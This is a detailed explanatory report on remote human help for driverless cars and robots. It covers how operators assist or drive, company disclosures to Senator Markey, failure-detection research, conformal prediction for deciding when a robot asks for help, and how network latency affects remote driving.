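# Remote human help for robots: cost, speed and safety

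## What is remote help for robots, and who gives it?

Remote help for robots means that a person in another place steps in when a robot meets a situation its software cannot handle. Driverless taxis and trucks, delivery robots, warehouse picking robots and the first home robots all rely on it. The person may answer a yes-or-no question within seconds or take over the controls. Companies have different titles for this worker, such as "fleet response agent" at Waymo and "tactician" at Zoox, which both run driverless taxis in US cities. This report uses *operator* for all of them.

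Many robots need help only occasionally. In Seoul, the delivery robots of Baemin, a Korean food-delivery platform, cover 99.2 per cent of their distance with no human intervention, according to Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*. Although the title refers to journeys, the figure is a share of distance. The robots deliver within about 2.5 kilometres of a store, and 0.8 per cent of a 2.5-kilometre trip is 20 metres, so a robot could need help at one crossing on every such trip and still reach 99.2 per cent.

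### One help request, step by step

Much of what outsiders know about the procedure comes from seven driverless-vehicle companies' own accounts, which they sent in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. The companies were the truck company Aurora (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*), Motional, May Mobility, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox.

Motional's letter describes an ordinary case in which a car reaches a pick-up area where the traffic controls do not match what its software expects. The car stops and sends a *help request*, a message containing the sensor data an operator needs and the software's proposed plan. In Las Vegas, an operator checks the outside cameras (the cabin cameras and microphones are off limits) and either approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round the blockage instead of waiting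 for it to clear. The software checks the surroundings again when the car is about to move. If something is in the path, the car stays where it is, whatever the operator suggested. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, the car remains stopped and Motional may send someone out to it.

This report calls the stop in this sequence a *safe stop*, which car engineers call a minimal risk condition. It is only relatively safe, since the standard definition allows a car to stop in its current lane as well as on the shoulder. The software's power to refuse an unsafe instruction is the *onboard veto*.

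*Latency* is the time a signal takes to travel between robot and operator, typically a fraction of a second. *Handling time* is how long a request occupies the operator, from opening it to being free again. In its letter, Waymo puts the average wait for an answer, including both signal travel and the operator's thinking, at "a matter of seconds". It adds that its software resolves the vast majority of requests on its own before the operator replies. For example, a vehicle blocking the road may drive off.

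### From a yes or no to the controls

The simplest help an operator can give is to confirm a fact. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones, where the software sends the operator a question about which lane the cones close. Before answering, the operator can watch live camera feeds, rewind them, and look at a 3D picture of what the car has detected.

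The answer to such a small question can still determine what the car does. On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" and an operator in Michigan replied "No". The car then drove past the bus, which Texas law forbids. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US accident investigators.

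At the next level of help, the operator decides on options the robot proposes. According to May Mobility's letter, its operators, all in Ann Arbor, Michigan, can only suggest or approve driving choices that the vehicle has proposed and that may go beyond its pre-approved behaviour. The software can still reject, adjust or delay what they approve.

Operators can also draw a path for a robot. Waymo's cars do not normally cross private driveways, but on one blocked, narrow street an operator guided a car to use that space so a truck could pass. In another case from Waymo's letter, a car held off on a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road cleared, the car backed up and rejoined it along a path the operator proposed.

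The next kind of help is a short commanded movement. In its letter, Tesla lists a forward or reverse "nudge", which is a slow move over a short distance. Waymo has a similar tool for a car stranded beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained operator can prompt the car forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

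The most direct form of help is full *remote control*, in which the operator commands the robot's movements. Tesla allows this for its taxis as a last resort. The operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and the car then limits its speed to 10 miles per hour. The letter that gives these limits says elsewhere that the car must be stationary first. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that the Chinese companies Baidu Apollo Go and WeRide use actual teleoperation, unlike Waymo and Zoox.

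Direct control is a common form of help for robots that handle objects. Aktoria Robotics, a San Francisco startup, supplies people who take over when a robot gets stuck or encounters an unfamiliar object (International Business Times, *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs*, 2026). Another startup, Avea Robotics, sells software for steering robots through a virtual-reality headset (Y Combinator, *Avea Robotics*). 1X planned for remote operators to guide its home robot through chores it had not learned.

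### Assistance and driving

The car industry divides this range in two, using terms from SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. The remote-support terms were new that year, according to SAE's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

J3016 defines *remote assistance* as "information or advice" that a distant person gives to a vehicle that is driving itself when it meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The automated system still performs the whole "dynamic driving task", meaning the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed, and detecting and reacting to objects. The standard gives two examples. In one, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and a person looking through its cameras sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In the other, the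 person supplies a new path around roadworks, so providing a path also counts as assistance.

In *remote driving*, a distant person performs part or all of the driving task in real time, including braking, steering and accelerating. A remote driver has the authority to overrule the automated system, and J3016 does not count remote driving as driving automation. J3016 also avoids the word "teleoperation" because writers define it inconsistently. For robots in general, the same distinction separates remote control from remote assistance, in which the robot's software carries out the plan.

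The nudge falls between the two. An operator who sets a car rolling at a fixed steering angle seems to be doing part of the driving task, though Waymo wrote in its letter that it has never used remote driving. The British standards body, BSI (2023), adapted the American definition and widened it to cover information for passengers and other road users, but excluded any immediate safety-critical intervention.

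Companies care so much about whether their remote operators advise or drive partly for engineering reasons. If the operator only advises, a slow, broken or missing connection should not cause a crash. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe when nobody answers its request, for instance by pulling off the freeway. Zoox argues in its letter that if latency makes an operator's view of the street out of date, the car will not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. Remote driving lacks this protection because the car depends on the person's reactions. Security is another reason. Aurora built its trucks without any way to steer or brake them remotely, and argues that an intruder therefore cannot do so either.

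A company also has something to lose if its remote workers count as drivers. Drivers need qualifications, and about half of Waymo's operators work in the Philippines, with Philippine licences. Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argues that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", even if they are not full teleoperators (*Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, written the day after a Senate hearing on the subject). *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, adds that cars which need frequent help undercut their makers' claims of autonomy, regardless of who is driving.

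The disagreement is about whether a person can control a car without touching its controls. By the engineering definition, the operator in the school-bus case was plainly assisting. Yet the car had already stopped, and it set off after a one-word answer from the operator in Michigan. Markey's office takes this as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. An onboard veto can work well against a path that runs into a cyclist, because the sensors detect the cyclist. But the office's objection seems right when an operator wrongly answers a question the software could not settle, because the veto then has much less information to work with. Investigators have not yet determined the probable cause in Austin, so applying this explanation to that case is an inference from the sequence of events.

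### Answering calls and keeping watch

The phrase "event-driven" in the definition distinguishes a person who waits for requests from one who watches the robot all the time and steps in on their own judgement. J3016 illustrates the difference with a telephone. Someone who notices it ringing was not necessarily monitoring it.

Waymo's operators respond to requests from cars. After each answer they return to a pool and may next hear from any car in the fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 operators on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars each, which is too many to watch constantly. The number of robots one person can look after without the robots losing too much time waiting is called *robots per operator*, or fan-out. Tesla's operators watch the queue of requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns them one. Zoox's practice is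 less clear. Its letter says that the help centre "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", but also that its operators are not involved until a request arrives.

Outside the car industry, having robots call a remote person for help is still a selling point for startups. The Avea profile criticizes the practice of keeping a robot company's staff on site "just to babysit deployments". Y Combinator's *InLoop Robotics* describes another startup's warehouses, where the system detects a failure, tries to recover, and brings in a remote operator only if that does not work.

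Calling is weaker than watching in one respect, because it depends on the robot's software noticing that something is wrong. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, an article on guidance that an industry consortium issued in 2023, Koopman says frequent calls may be a concern for economies of scale but are not a sign of danger. Koopman says the danger is a vehicle that should have called but instead "is driving confused without realizing it".

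### An older idea

Engineers met these problems long before driverless cars. In the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan at MIT studied people working a mechanical arm through a delayed signal, as they would if the arm were on the Moon. The operators learned to move the arm a little, stop, and wait to see the result. To avoid this, Ferrell and Sheridan proposed *supervisory control*, in which a person sets goals and a computer beside the arm carries out the movements. Direct control also succeeded in some cases. A US Navy vehicle on a cable helped recover a hydrogen bomb from the sea floor off Spain in 1966, a Soviet crew on Earth drove the Lunokhod 1 rover across the Moon from 1970, and surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg in 2001. Remote assistance for cars is close to supervisory control, except that the computer now decides when to involve the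 supervisor.

### Who answers, and what attention costs

The seven companies that wrote to Markey all use some form of the *vetted-staff model*, in which help comes only from workers whom the company or its contractor screens, trains and monitors. Waymo, for example, asks for a five-year clean driving record, certifies operators separately for each type of request, and randomly tests 45 per cent of them for drugs and alcohol every three months.

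In the *open-pool model*, a platform sends requests to a large and changing set of workers it recruits on demand, much as gig-work apps hand out deliveries. Somebody may be free to help at any hour without the company paying people to wait, but the company has less control over who helps.

Aktoria falls in between. It rents out trained operators in the United States, India and Mexico, so robot companies don't have to hire their own. In its launch post on Y Combinator's *Aktoria Robotics* page, the company says that every "autonomous" robot readers have seen this year "had a human behind it", a claim that helps sell its service.

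Under any model, a company pays for human attention. More attention costs more money, because operators who can respond at once must spend part of their shift idle, and a robot loses time whenever it stands still while someone reads the scene. The effect on risk is less clear. In the school-bus case, a car that had been standing still made an illegal and dangerous manoeuvre after a person answered it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that weeks later, also in Austin, a confused Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and a police officer had to get in and drive the car out of the way. Faster or more forceful remote help might have removed a risk there. Tesla justifies its 10-mile-an-hour remote control by saying it can move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder. But remote control also exposes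 the car to operator mistakes and signal delay, and the accident records of Waymo and Tesla only partly test which danger is greater. Industry-wide figures on how often operators step in would help, but all seven companies refused to give theirs to Markey's office.

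## How does a robot know that it needs help?

Where operators wait for robots to call, they can only solve the problems that the robot's own software detects. The software usually computes a score from signals such as an unfamiliar camera image or a plan that keeps changing, and requests help when the score passes a threshold.

A robot can make two mistakes in judging whether it needs help. It may ask when it would have managed alone, which takes up an operator's time and leaves the robot standing still. Or it may carry on and fail without asking, which is a *silent failure*.

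### Why a threshold trades one error for the other

Suppose a robot attempts 1,000 tasks and would fail at 50 of them without help. Its detector catches 90 per cent of those failures and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of the other 950 tasks. The operators receive 45 useful requests and 95 needless ones, and 5 tasks fail without a request. About two-thirds of the requests are needless, although the detector is right nine times out of ten, because the robot would succeed at 19 tasks for every one it would fail.

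A lower threshold makes the robot ask for help more often. The rates in this table are invented to illustrate the pattern over 1,000 tasks.

| Case | Useful requests | Needless requests | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above (catches 90%, false alarms on 10%) | 45 | 95 | 5 |
| Lower threshold (catches 98%, false alarms on 30%) | 49 | 285 | 1 |
| Higher threshold (catches 70%, false alarms on 2%) | 35 | 19 | 15 |
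| Better robot that fails at 1% of tasks, detector as in the example | 9 | 99 | 1 |

In the last row, cutting failures by four fifths removes less than a quarter of the requests, because most requests were false alarms on tasks that were going well. Companies that expect better robots to need far fewer operators also have to improve the detector.

The right threshold depends on how much each kind of error costs. In the first row, 140 requests prevent at most 45 failures, or about three requests per failure prevented. Asking is worthwhile if a failure costs more than three requests, which is true of a crash but perhaps not of a badly folded towel. Needless requests also delay urgent ones, and a surge can overwhelm the operators, as Waymo found during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

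In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) compare two options for a robot that has just failed, which are to act on its own diagnosis or to ask a person first. They measure both in retries. The right repair counts as 1 retry, a wrong repair as 11, and a question as 3. The person gives the right cause 80 per cent of the time, an unhelpful answer 15 per cent and a wrong one 5 per cent. If *p* is the probability that the robot's diagnosis is correct, acting takes an average of 11 − 10*p* retries and asking takes 6 − 1.5*p*, so the robot should ask when *p* is below about 0.59. A robot that is right 40 per cent of the time can expect 7.0 retries if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. At 80 per cent, it can expect 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks. If a question counts as only 1 retry, the robot should ask whenever *p* is below 0.82, and if it counts as 10, the robot should never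 ask.

The arithmetic is easy once *p* is known, but *p* is hard to estimate. The main methods differ in the evidence they use.

### Disagreement and novelty

One method trains several copies of the same neural network on different random portions of the training examples. The copies' outputs differ more in situations where examples were scarce, so the spread of the outputs serves as a measure of uncertainty. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) used this measure to decide which of 100 simulated robots should get help from a few people, whose corrections also trained the robots. The system first helped robots that were already stuck, then the most uncertain ones, then those with the highest estimated risk of getting stuck. It achieved up to 8.8 times as much robot performance per unit of human effort as the alternatives tested.

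Running several copies of a large model is slow, so researchers have looked for faster ways to measure disagreement. One is to draw several plans from a single model and compare them, but this also adds delay. In *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), drawing ten plans instead of one made two robot models 1.5 and 2.2 times slower. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids extra plans by comparing each plan with the next. Many robots plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few, and plan again, so the unused end of the old plan overlaps with the start of the new one. If the two keep disagreeing, the robot is probably in trouble. The method averages the disagreement over time, because a robot may change its plan once or twice for good reasons.

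Novelty detection compares the present situation with the training data. Seligmann and colleagues compare the numbers inside the model just before it produces a movement. They compute the average *μ* and covariance Σ of these numbers over the training examples. The covariance measures how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. For a new situation with numbers *f*, the squared distance from the training data is (*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*). A deviation counts for more in directions where the training examples hardly varied.

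Novelty detectors do not need recordings of failures, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) showed that such a detector can catch kinds of failure it has not encountered before. But robots do not always fail in new situations. According to Gu and colleagues, robot models that succeed at 80 to 90 per cent of familiar tasks still succeed at 30 to 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones, so a detector that treats everything new as a failure will raise many false alarms.

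### Learning what failure looks like

Gu and colleagues instead trained a detector on both successes and failures of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. When these models were failing, whatever the task, their internal numbers fell into roughly the same region, which the researchers call a "failure zone". A small network can learn to recognise that region and produce a failure score at each moment, adding less than a thousandth of a second.

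Training labels usually record that a run failed but not when the failure began. A robot that drops a carrot beside the bowl may have done everything right until then, so labelling every moment of the run as a failure teaches the detector to score good movements as failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two training rules to address this. First, the highest failure score in a failed run must exceed the highest in a successful run by a set margin. Second, the sharpest rise in score within a failed run is treated as the start of the failure, and the average score after it must be higher than the average before it.

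Both detectors base their alarms on what has happened so far. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a forecast. A second network uses the current scene and the robot's next movements to predict how the scene will look to the detector afterwards. The alarm goes off if either the present scene or the predicted one scores too high, which in principle lets a robot stop before it knocks something over.

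### Asking when an instruction is ambiguous

A robot can move perfectly and still do the wrong thing because the instruction was unclear. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. The paper's method, KnowNo, uses *conformal prediction* to decide when to ask. This statistical technique turns unreliable confidence figures into a guarantee about how often a shortlist contains the right answer.

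A language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds an option E for "an option not listed here". The model then gives each letter a probability. These probabilities can't be taken at face value, since language models are often confident and wrong, so KnowNo calibrates them:

1. People mark the correct option in a *calibration set* of 400 example situations. This took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks.
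2. Each example gets a *score*, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. A high score means the model thought the truth unlikely.
3. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 15 per cent. The software sorts the 400 scores from low to high and takes the one in position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st. This is the *quantile*. Suppose it is 0.92.
4. In a new situation, the software keeps every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.92, or 8 per cent. These options form the *prediction set*.
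5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If more than one remains, it asks a person to choose.

If the model gives the plastic bowl 60 per cent, the metal bowl 30 per cent and every other option less than 8 per cent, the robot asks which bowl. If it gives the plastic bowl 95 per cent, the robot goes ahead.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions among them. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st score is therefore at least 341 in 401, just over 85 per cent, and whenever that happens the correct option is in the prediction set. (Ren and colleagues make the quantile slightly stricter, so that they can be 99 per cent sure their particular 400 examples are good enough. For tasks with several steps, they score the whole sequence by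 its worst step.)

The argument holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gets high scores on the calibration set, so more options stay in and the robot asks for help more often. In one test, GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, still reached the target success rate, but it asked for help in 86 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for Google's PaLM 2.

The guarantee covers the share of successes over many situations, not the outcome in any particular one, and it no longer holds if the situations change. A robot calibrated in one kitchen may meet stranger objects and vaguer instructions in another, and the method cannot detect that its 85 per cent no longer applies. The guarantee also assumes that people answer truthfully, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. Even when all this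 holds, the 15 per cent of failures that the guarantee permits includes cases where the robot asks for help and the person, finding no correct option on the list, stops it, as well as cases where the only option left is wrong and the robot carries it out without asking.

The 2023 results show that asking for help can raise a robot's success rate, but that the robot may need help often. In a real kitchen, with a target success rate of 85 per cent, the robot chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time but completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, because its movements sometimes failed. It asked for help in 67 per cent of tasks, against 81 per cent for a simpler method with the same planning success. In a longer task, sorting toy food on a table, the robot had a success rate of 74 per cent against a target of 75 per cent, compared with 38 per cent without help. But it asked at least once in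 92 per cent of the trials, which would be hard to sustain with paid operators.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions or drop the assumptions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller prediction sets, so that the robot asks less. *Introspective Planning* gives the model worked examples of reasoning about ambiguity. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) no longer assumes that movements succeed. The robot generates several possible movements and predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, compares the results with the instruction. The list of options includes "none of the above". If one movement remains after calibration, the robot makes it, and if several remain, it asks a question in words. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over its movements. This division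 is useful for remote help because answering a question needs only remote assistance, while taking over the robot's movements needs remote control. In ambiguous situations the method did 30 per cent better than versions without calibration.

### How well failure detectors work

Most of the recent detectors also use conformal prediction to set the threshold, but they calibrate on successful runs. This limits the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm, for example to 15 per cent, without guaranteeing how many failures the detector catches. KnowNo instead guarantees a limit on failures, but not on the number of questions the robot asks. An operator manager might prefer a limit on false alarms and a safety engineer a limit on missed failures, and a single threshold cannot guarantee both.

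Researchers usually report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. The detector in the 1,000-task example scores 0.90, and random guessing scores 0.50.

By this measure the best detectors are now good in the laboratory. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares each run with recordings of people doing the same task and raises an alarm when even the closest recording is too different. Each alarm puts a request in a queue, and the oldest request goes to an idle operator. In tests on a real robot arm that poured marbles, hung up a mug, put a mango in a drawer and folded a towel, the detector scored nearly 0.95 on average, over 20 per cent better than the best earlier method. If both halves of that score were 95 per cent, and 50 of every 1,000 tasks failed, the detector would produce about 48 useful requests, 48 needless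 ones and 2 or 3 silent failures per 1,000 tasks. That is a large improvement, though half the requests would still be needless. The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers put the robot and the objects in matching positions for every trial within a round.

Detectors do worse on unfamiliar tasks, which matters for a home robot that gets new chores all the time. In simulation, Park and colleagues found that a distance-based novelty detector's score fell from 0.67 on familiar tasks to 0.51 on unfamiliar ones, no better than guessing. On a real arm moving cubes, the score of one version of Gu and colleagues' detector fell from 0.99 to 0.80. Park and colleagues' own detector scored much better, with 0.97 on familiar cube tasks, 0.91 on unfamiliar ones, and 0.97 on both familiar and unfamiliar kitchen tasks. But their unfamiliar tasks used the same robot in the same laboratory,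 so the drop could be larger in a new home.

A detector also has to raise its alarm in time, which can mean accepting lower accuracy. On one simulated benchmark in Liu and colleagues' experiments, an earlier method scored 0.81 for accuracy but raised its alarm on average 81 per cent of the way through a failing run. Their forecasting method scored 0.77 and raised it after 33 per cent. (Both averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run.) If an operator takes seconds or minutes to respond, the earlier alarm may matter more than the four points of accuracy, especially if the robot is about to do something it can't undo.

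It is less clear that a robot can rely on a general vision-language model, without special detectors, to say when it needs help. Pathak and Krishna gave six such models simulated failures with known causes and let them act or ask. The models' stated confidence was useless. Qwen2.5-VL gave a confidence of 50 for every failed grasp, and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 even when it answered that the cause "cannot be determined". Qwen almost entirely stopped choosing "cannot be determined" when that answer was moved from last to first in the list. None of the models changed how often it asked when questions became more expensive. These were fairly small open models, and the strongest current ones may do better, but developers should test a model's stated confidence before building a help system on it.

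When the models did ask a question, the answer helped. Four models that had been no better than always guessing the most common cause identified the right one 70 to 81 per cent of the time after one answer from a simulated person who was right 80 per cent of the time. Sometimes the robot's other sensors were more useful than a question, though. For failed grasps, a simple program identified the cause 99 per cent of the time from force measurements in the wrist and gripper, while no program that used only camera images did better than 55 per cent.

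### When the robot is confidently wrong

All these methods look for signs of trouble in the robot, but some failures produce none. Several copies of a model trained on similar data can agree on the same mistake. A familiar-looking scene passes a novelty test even if the robot has misread it. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and they warn against relying on it alone around people. Phil Koopman had the same worry about cars that should call for help but don't.

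A second monitor can catch failures that the first one misses, but it also adds false alarms. In the example above, 855 good tasks and 5 failures produce no request. If a second monitor caught half of those failures and raised a false alarm on 10 per cent of those good tasks, it would find two or three more failures and make about 86 more needless requests. That may be worthwhile for a car but not for a robot that packs socks.

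The monitor's mistakes also have to differ from the robot's. Park and colleagues tried a general vision-language model as an outside judge of the robot's camera images. It scored 0.71 and took 2.3 seconds per judgement, while their own detector scored 0.84 and took a thousandth of a second. Such a model might still catch a robot that is doing the wrong task well, and Seligmann and colleagues suggest using one for that purpose. Pathak and Krishna's experiment with force measurements suggests that adding a different kind of sensor is more promising than having a second model judge the same images. A time limit helps too, because it catches a robot that has confidently stopped, though not one that has confidently finished the wrong task.

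People nearby have an advantage over any of these monitors, because they can see the result and they know what they wanted. A customer notices the wrong order and a passenger notices a car going round in circles. But they often notice late. The police officer in Austin moved the Waymo car after it had blocked the ambulance. There may also be no passenger to object, as when the empty Waymo car passed the school bus. Assigning people to watch robots is only a limited solution because, as Hoque and colleagues point out, people cannot concentrate on many robots at once and they tire.

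A customer's complaint should probably go to an operator, who can look through the cameras and work out what it means, rather than straight to the robot's software. When Pathak and Krishna rephrased the simulated person's answers in everyday language, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", the share that led to the right diagnosis fell from 79 to 54 per cent for one model and from 77 to 48 per cent for another. It stayed about the same for two other models.

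So a help button for customers and bystanders seems well worth having for slow, visible mistakes, such as a stuck car or a spilled drink. It does little for mistakes that happen fast or that nobody sees. The company may never learn of those, because its log of help requests includes only cases where someone or something called. To count silent failures, it has to inspect runs that produced no request. In the 1,000-task example, it would have to check about 170 of these runs, on average, to find one silent failure.

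## How long does remote help take to arrive?

Once a robot's software has found a problem, a request for help goes through several steps before the robot moves again. The times below are for driverless cars and come from company figures and laboratory experiments.

| Step | Typical time | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Software or a person notices the problem | From milliseconds to never | Better failure detectors |
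| The request and video travel to the operator | 0.1 to 0.3 seconds | Faster networks, nearer operators |
| The request waits for a free operator | Nothing, or a long time when many robots ask at once | More operators, better queues |
| The operator grasps the scene | About 3 to 20 seconds | Clearer displays, narrower questions |
| The operator decides and enters an answer | Seconds for a yes or no, longer for a path | Simpler controls |
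| The answer travels back | About 0.1 to 0.25 seconds | Faster networks, nearer operators |
| The robot checks the answer and moves | A moment if the way is clear | Nothing, if the way is blocked |

Better networks shorten only the two steps in which signals travel. If a whole exchange took ten seconds, halving the signal time would save about a quarter of a second.

People can be slow even to notice the problem, because a stuck car looks at first like one waiting at a red light. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to watch simulated fleets of three to nine driverless cars and pick out those that needed help. The cars halted for about 20 seconds on average, often for ordinary reasons such as traffic lights or passengers getting out. The longer a car stood still, the more often people stepped in, whether or not it needed help. A robot that requested help at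 every halt would also waste its operators' time, but waiting 20 seconds to make sure it was stuck would delay every real request by that long.

### How long the signal takes

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the car companies for their latencies as part of an investigation. The table shows the figures his office published, with round-trip times calculated from them. Aurora and Tesla did not provide any latencies.

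| Company | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | 200–280 ms |
| Waymo, US operators | 150 ms (median) | 300 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | 380 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms |
| Waymo, operators abroad | 250 ms (median) | 500 ms |
| Zoox | Worst case only, 333 ms | Up to 666 ms |

Motional's two figures probably differ so much because video travels in one direction and a short command in the other. The 2026 paper *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* found the same pattern in a simulated car, with a median delay of about 62 milliseconds for video and 8 to 10 for commands.

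Waymo and Markey's office disagree about whether it matters that half of Waymo's operators are overseas. Waymo argues in its letter that distance matters much less than network quality, since its US centres are more than 1,000 miles apart and have the same latency. The office replies that Waymo's own latency figure for operators abroad is two-thirds higher. Both points are fair. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so 1,000 miles adds only about 8 milliseconds. But Manila is some 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco, which adds at least 55 milliseconds each way. That is over half of the extra 100 milliseconds Waymo reports, and no network improvement can remove it.

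The published figures may also understate the delay an operator experiences. Waymo defines latency as the time needed to transmit information, which may leave out the time spent compressing and displaying the video. These steps can take longer than transmission. In *Driving Through the Network*, Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer (2026) ran a driving simulator and its video system on a single workstation, with no added network delay, and still measured 413 milliseconds between turning the steering wheel and seeing the result on the screen.

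Delays on mobile networks also vary from moment to moment. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite urban driving tests in the United States that found an average delay of 82 milliseconds over 4G, and another US measurement that reached 358 milliseconds. A company can plan more easily for a steady delay of a quarter of a second than for one that is usually short but sometimes very long. Waymo's operators have instructions to escalate the problem when the connection becomes unstable.

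### How far a robot moves in the meantime

This table converts delays into distance for a robot that keeps moving at a constant speed.

| Delay | Walking pace (3 mph) | 10 mph | 60 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds (Waymo round trip, US) | 0.4 m | 1.3 m | 8 m |
| 0.5 seconds (Waymo round trip, abroad) | 0.7 m | 2.2 m | 13 m |
| 5 seconds | 7 m | 22 m | 134 m |
| 20 seconds | 27 m | 89 m | 536 m |

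Signal delay alone matters little for a delivery robot on a pavement but a lot for a car on a freeway. While an operator thinks, even a slow robot travels several metres, and a car at 60 mph travels further than the range of most sensors. So robots usually stop, or nearly stop, before an operator acts. According to the experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a car alerts the operator while bringing itself to a safe state, and the operator normally takes over from a standstill.

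### Steering through a delay

Delay does the most harm when a person steers directly. If a remotely driven car drifts left, the operator sees the drift late and steers right. The picture does not change at once, so the operator tends to steer further. By the time the correction appears on the screen, the car has turned too far and the operator has to steer back. The car weaves unless the operator slows down or makes small movements and waits after each one, as Ferrell and Sheridan's volunteers did with their mechanical arm in the 1960s.

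*Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (Neumeier, 2023) describes a simulator experiment, first published in 2019, that measured how delay affects remote driving. Using three screens, a steering wheel and pedals, 28 people drove through a slalom of cones, along a winding road and into a parking space. The simulator delayed the picture and the commands by 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds each. A driver's correction therefore took up to 600 milliseconds longer to appear on screen, on top of the equipment's own delay of 67 milliseconds.

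Delay worsened driving most in the slalom. Median speed there fell from 20 kilometres per hour without added delay to 18 with the shorter delay and 15 with the longer one. With the longer delay, the typical driver turned the wheels as far as they would go, and drivers left their lane significantly more often. On the winding road, driving was about as good with the shorter delay as with none, but worse with the longer one. Parking, at about 4 kilometres per hour, showed no significant difference. Drivers rated their own workload nearly three times as high with the longer delay as with none. Neumeier concludes that a round-trip delay below 300 milliseconds is good enough for trained operators, but describes the results as first tendencies.

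Later experiments found similar effects. In *Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators' performance in inter-urban conditions* (2023), 72 people drove at higher speeds with delays of 50, 150 or 250 milliseconds. At 250 milliseconds they swerved more and kept a less steady distance from the car ahead than at 50, but at 150 they did not. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people drive a motorway and town route with scripted problems, such as a faulty railway crossing and pedestrians stepping out. Drivers made more steering corrections and had faster heartbeats with a total delay of about 700 milliseconds than with about 500.

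A delay can be a problem even at walking pace if there is little room. In *A Neural Network Based Teleoperation for Remote Controlled Vehicles* (2026), people changed lanes with a small remote-controlled vehicle on a banked road. At 1.2 metres per second with a 500-millisecond delay, a wheel ended up 15 centimetres over the lane border on average when the steering-assistance software was off.

The evidence on crashes is much weaker than the evidence on steering. In the 2023 experiment, crashes were 20 per cent more common at a delay of 250 milliseconds than at 50, but chance could explain the difference. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues found 2.3 times as many crashes with the longer delay, but there were so few crashes that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. It seems very likely that long delays make remote driving more dangerous, but these studies don't show by how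 much.

Markey's office cites the 2019 experiment as a sign that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The experiment's delay was 300 milliseconds in each direction, so comparing it with the companies' one-way figures is reasonable. Under Neumeier's stricter limit of 300 milliseconds for the round trip, only May Mobility is clearly fast enough for remote driving, and Waymo's US centres are right at the limit. Neither company drives its cars remotely. Tesla does so as a last resort, but it is one of the two companies that gave no figures. Tesla says in its letter that its software checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands.

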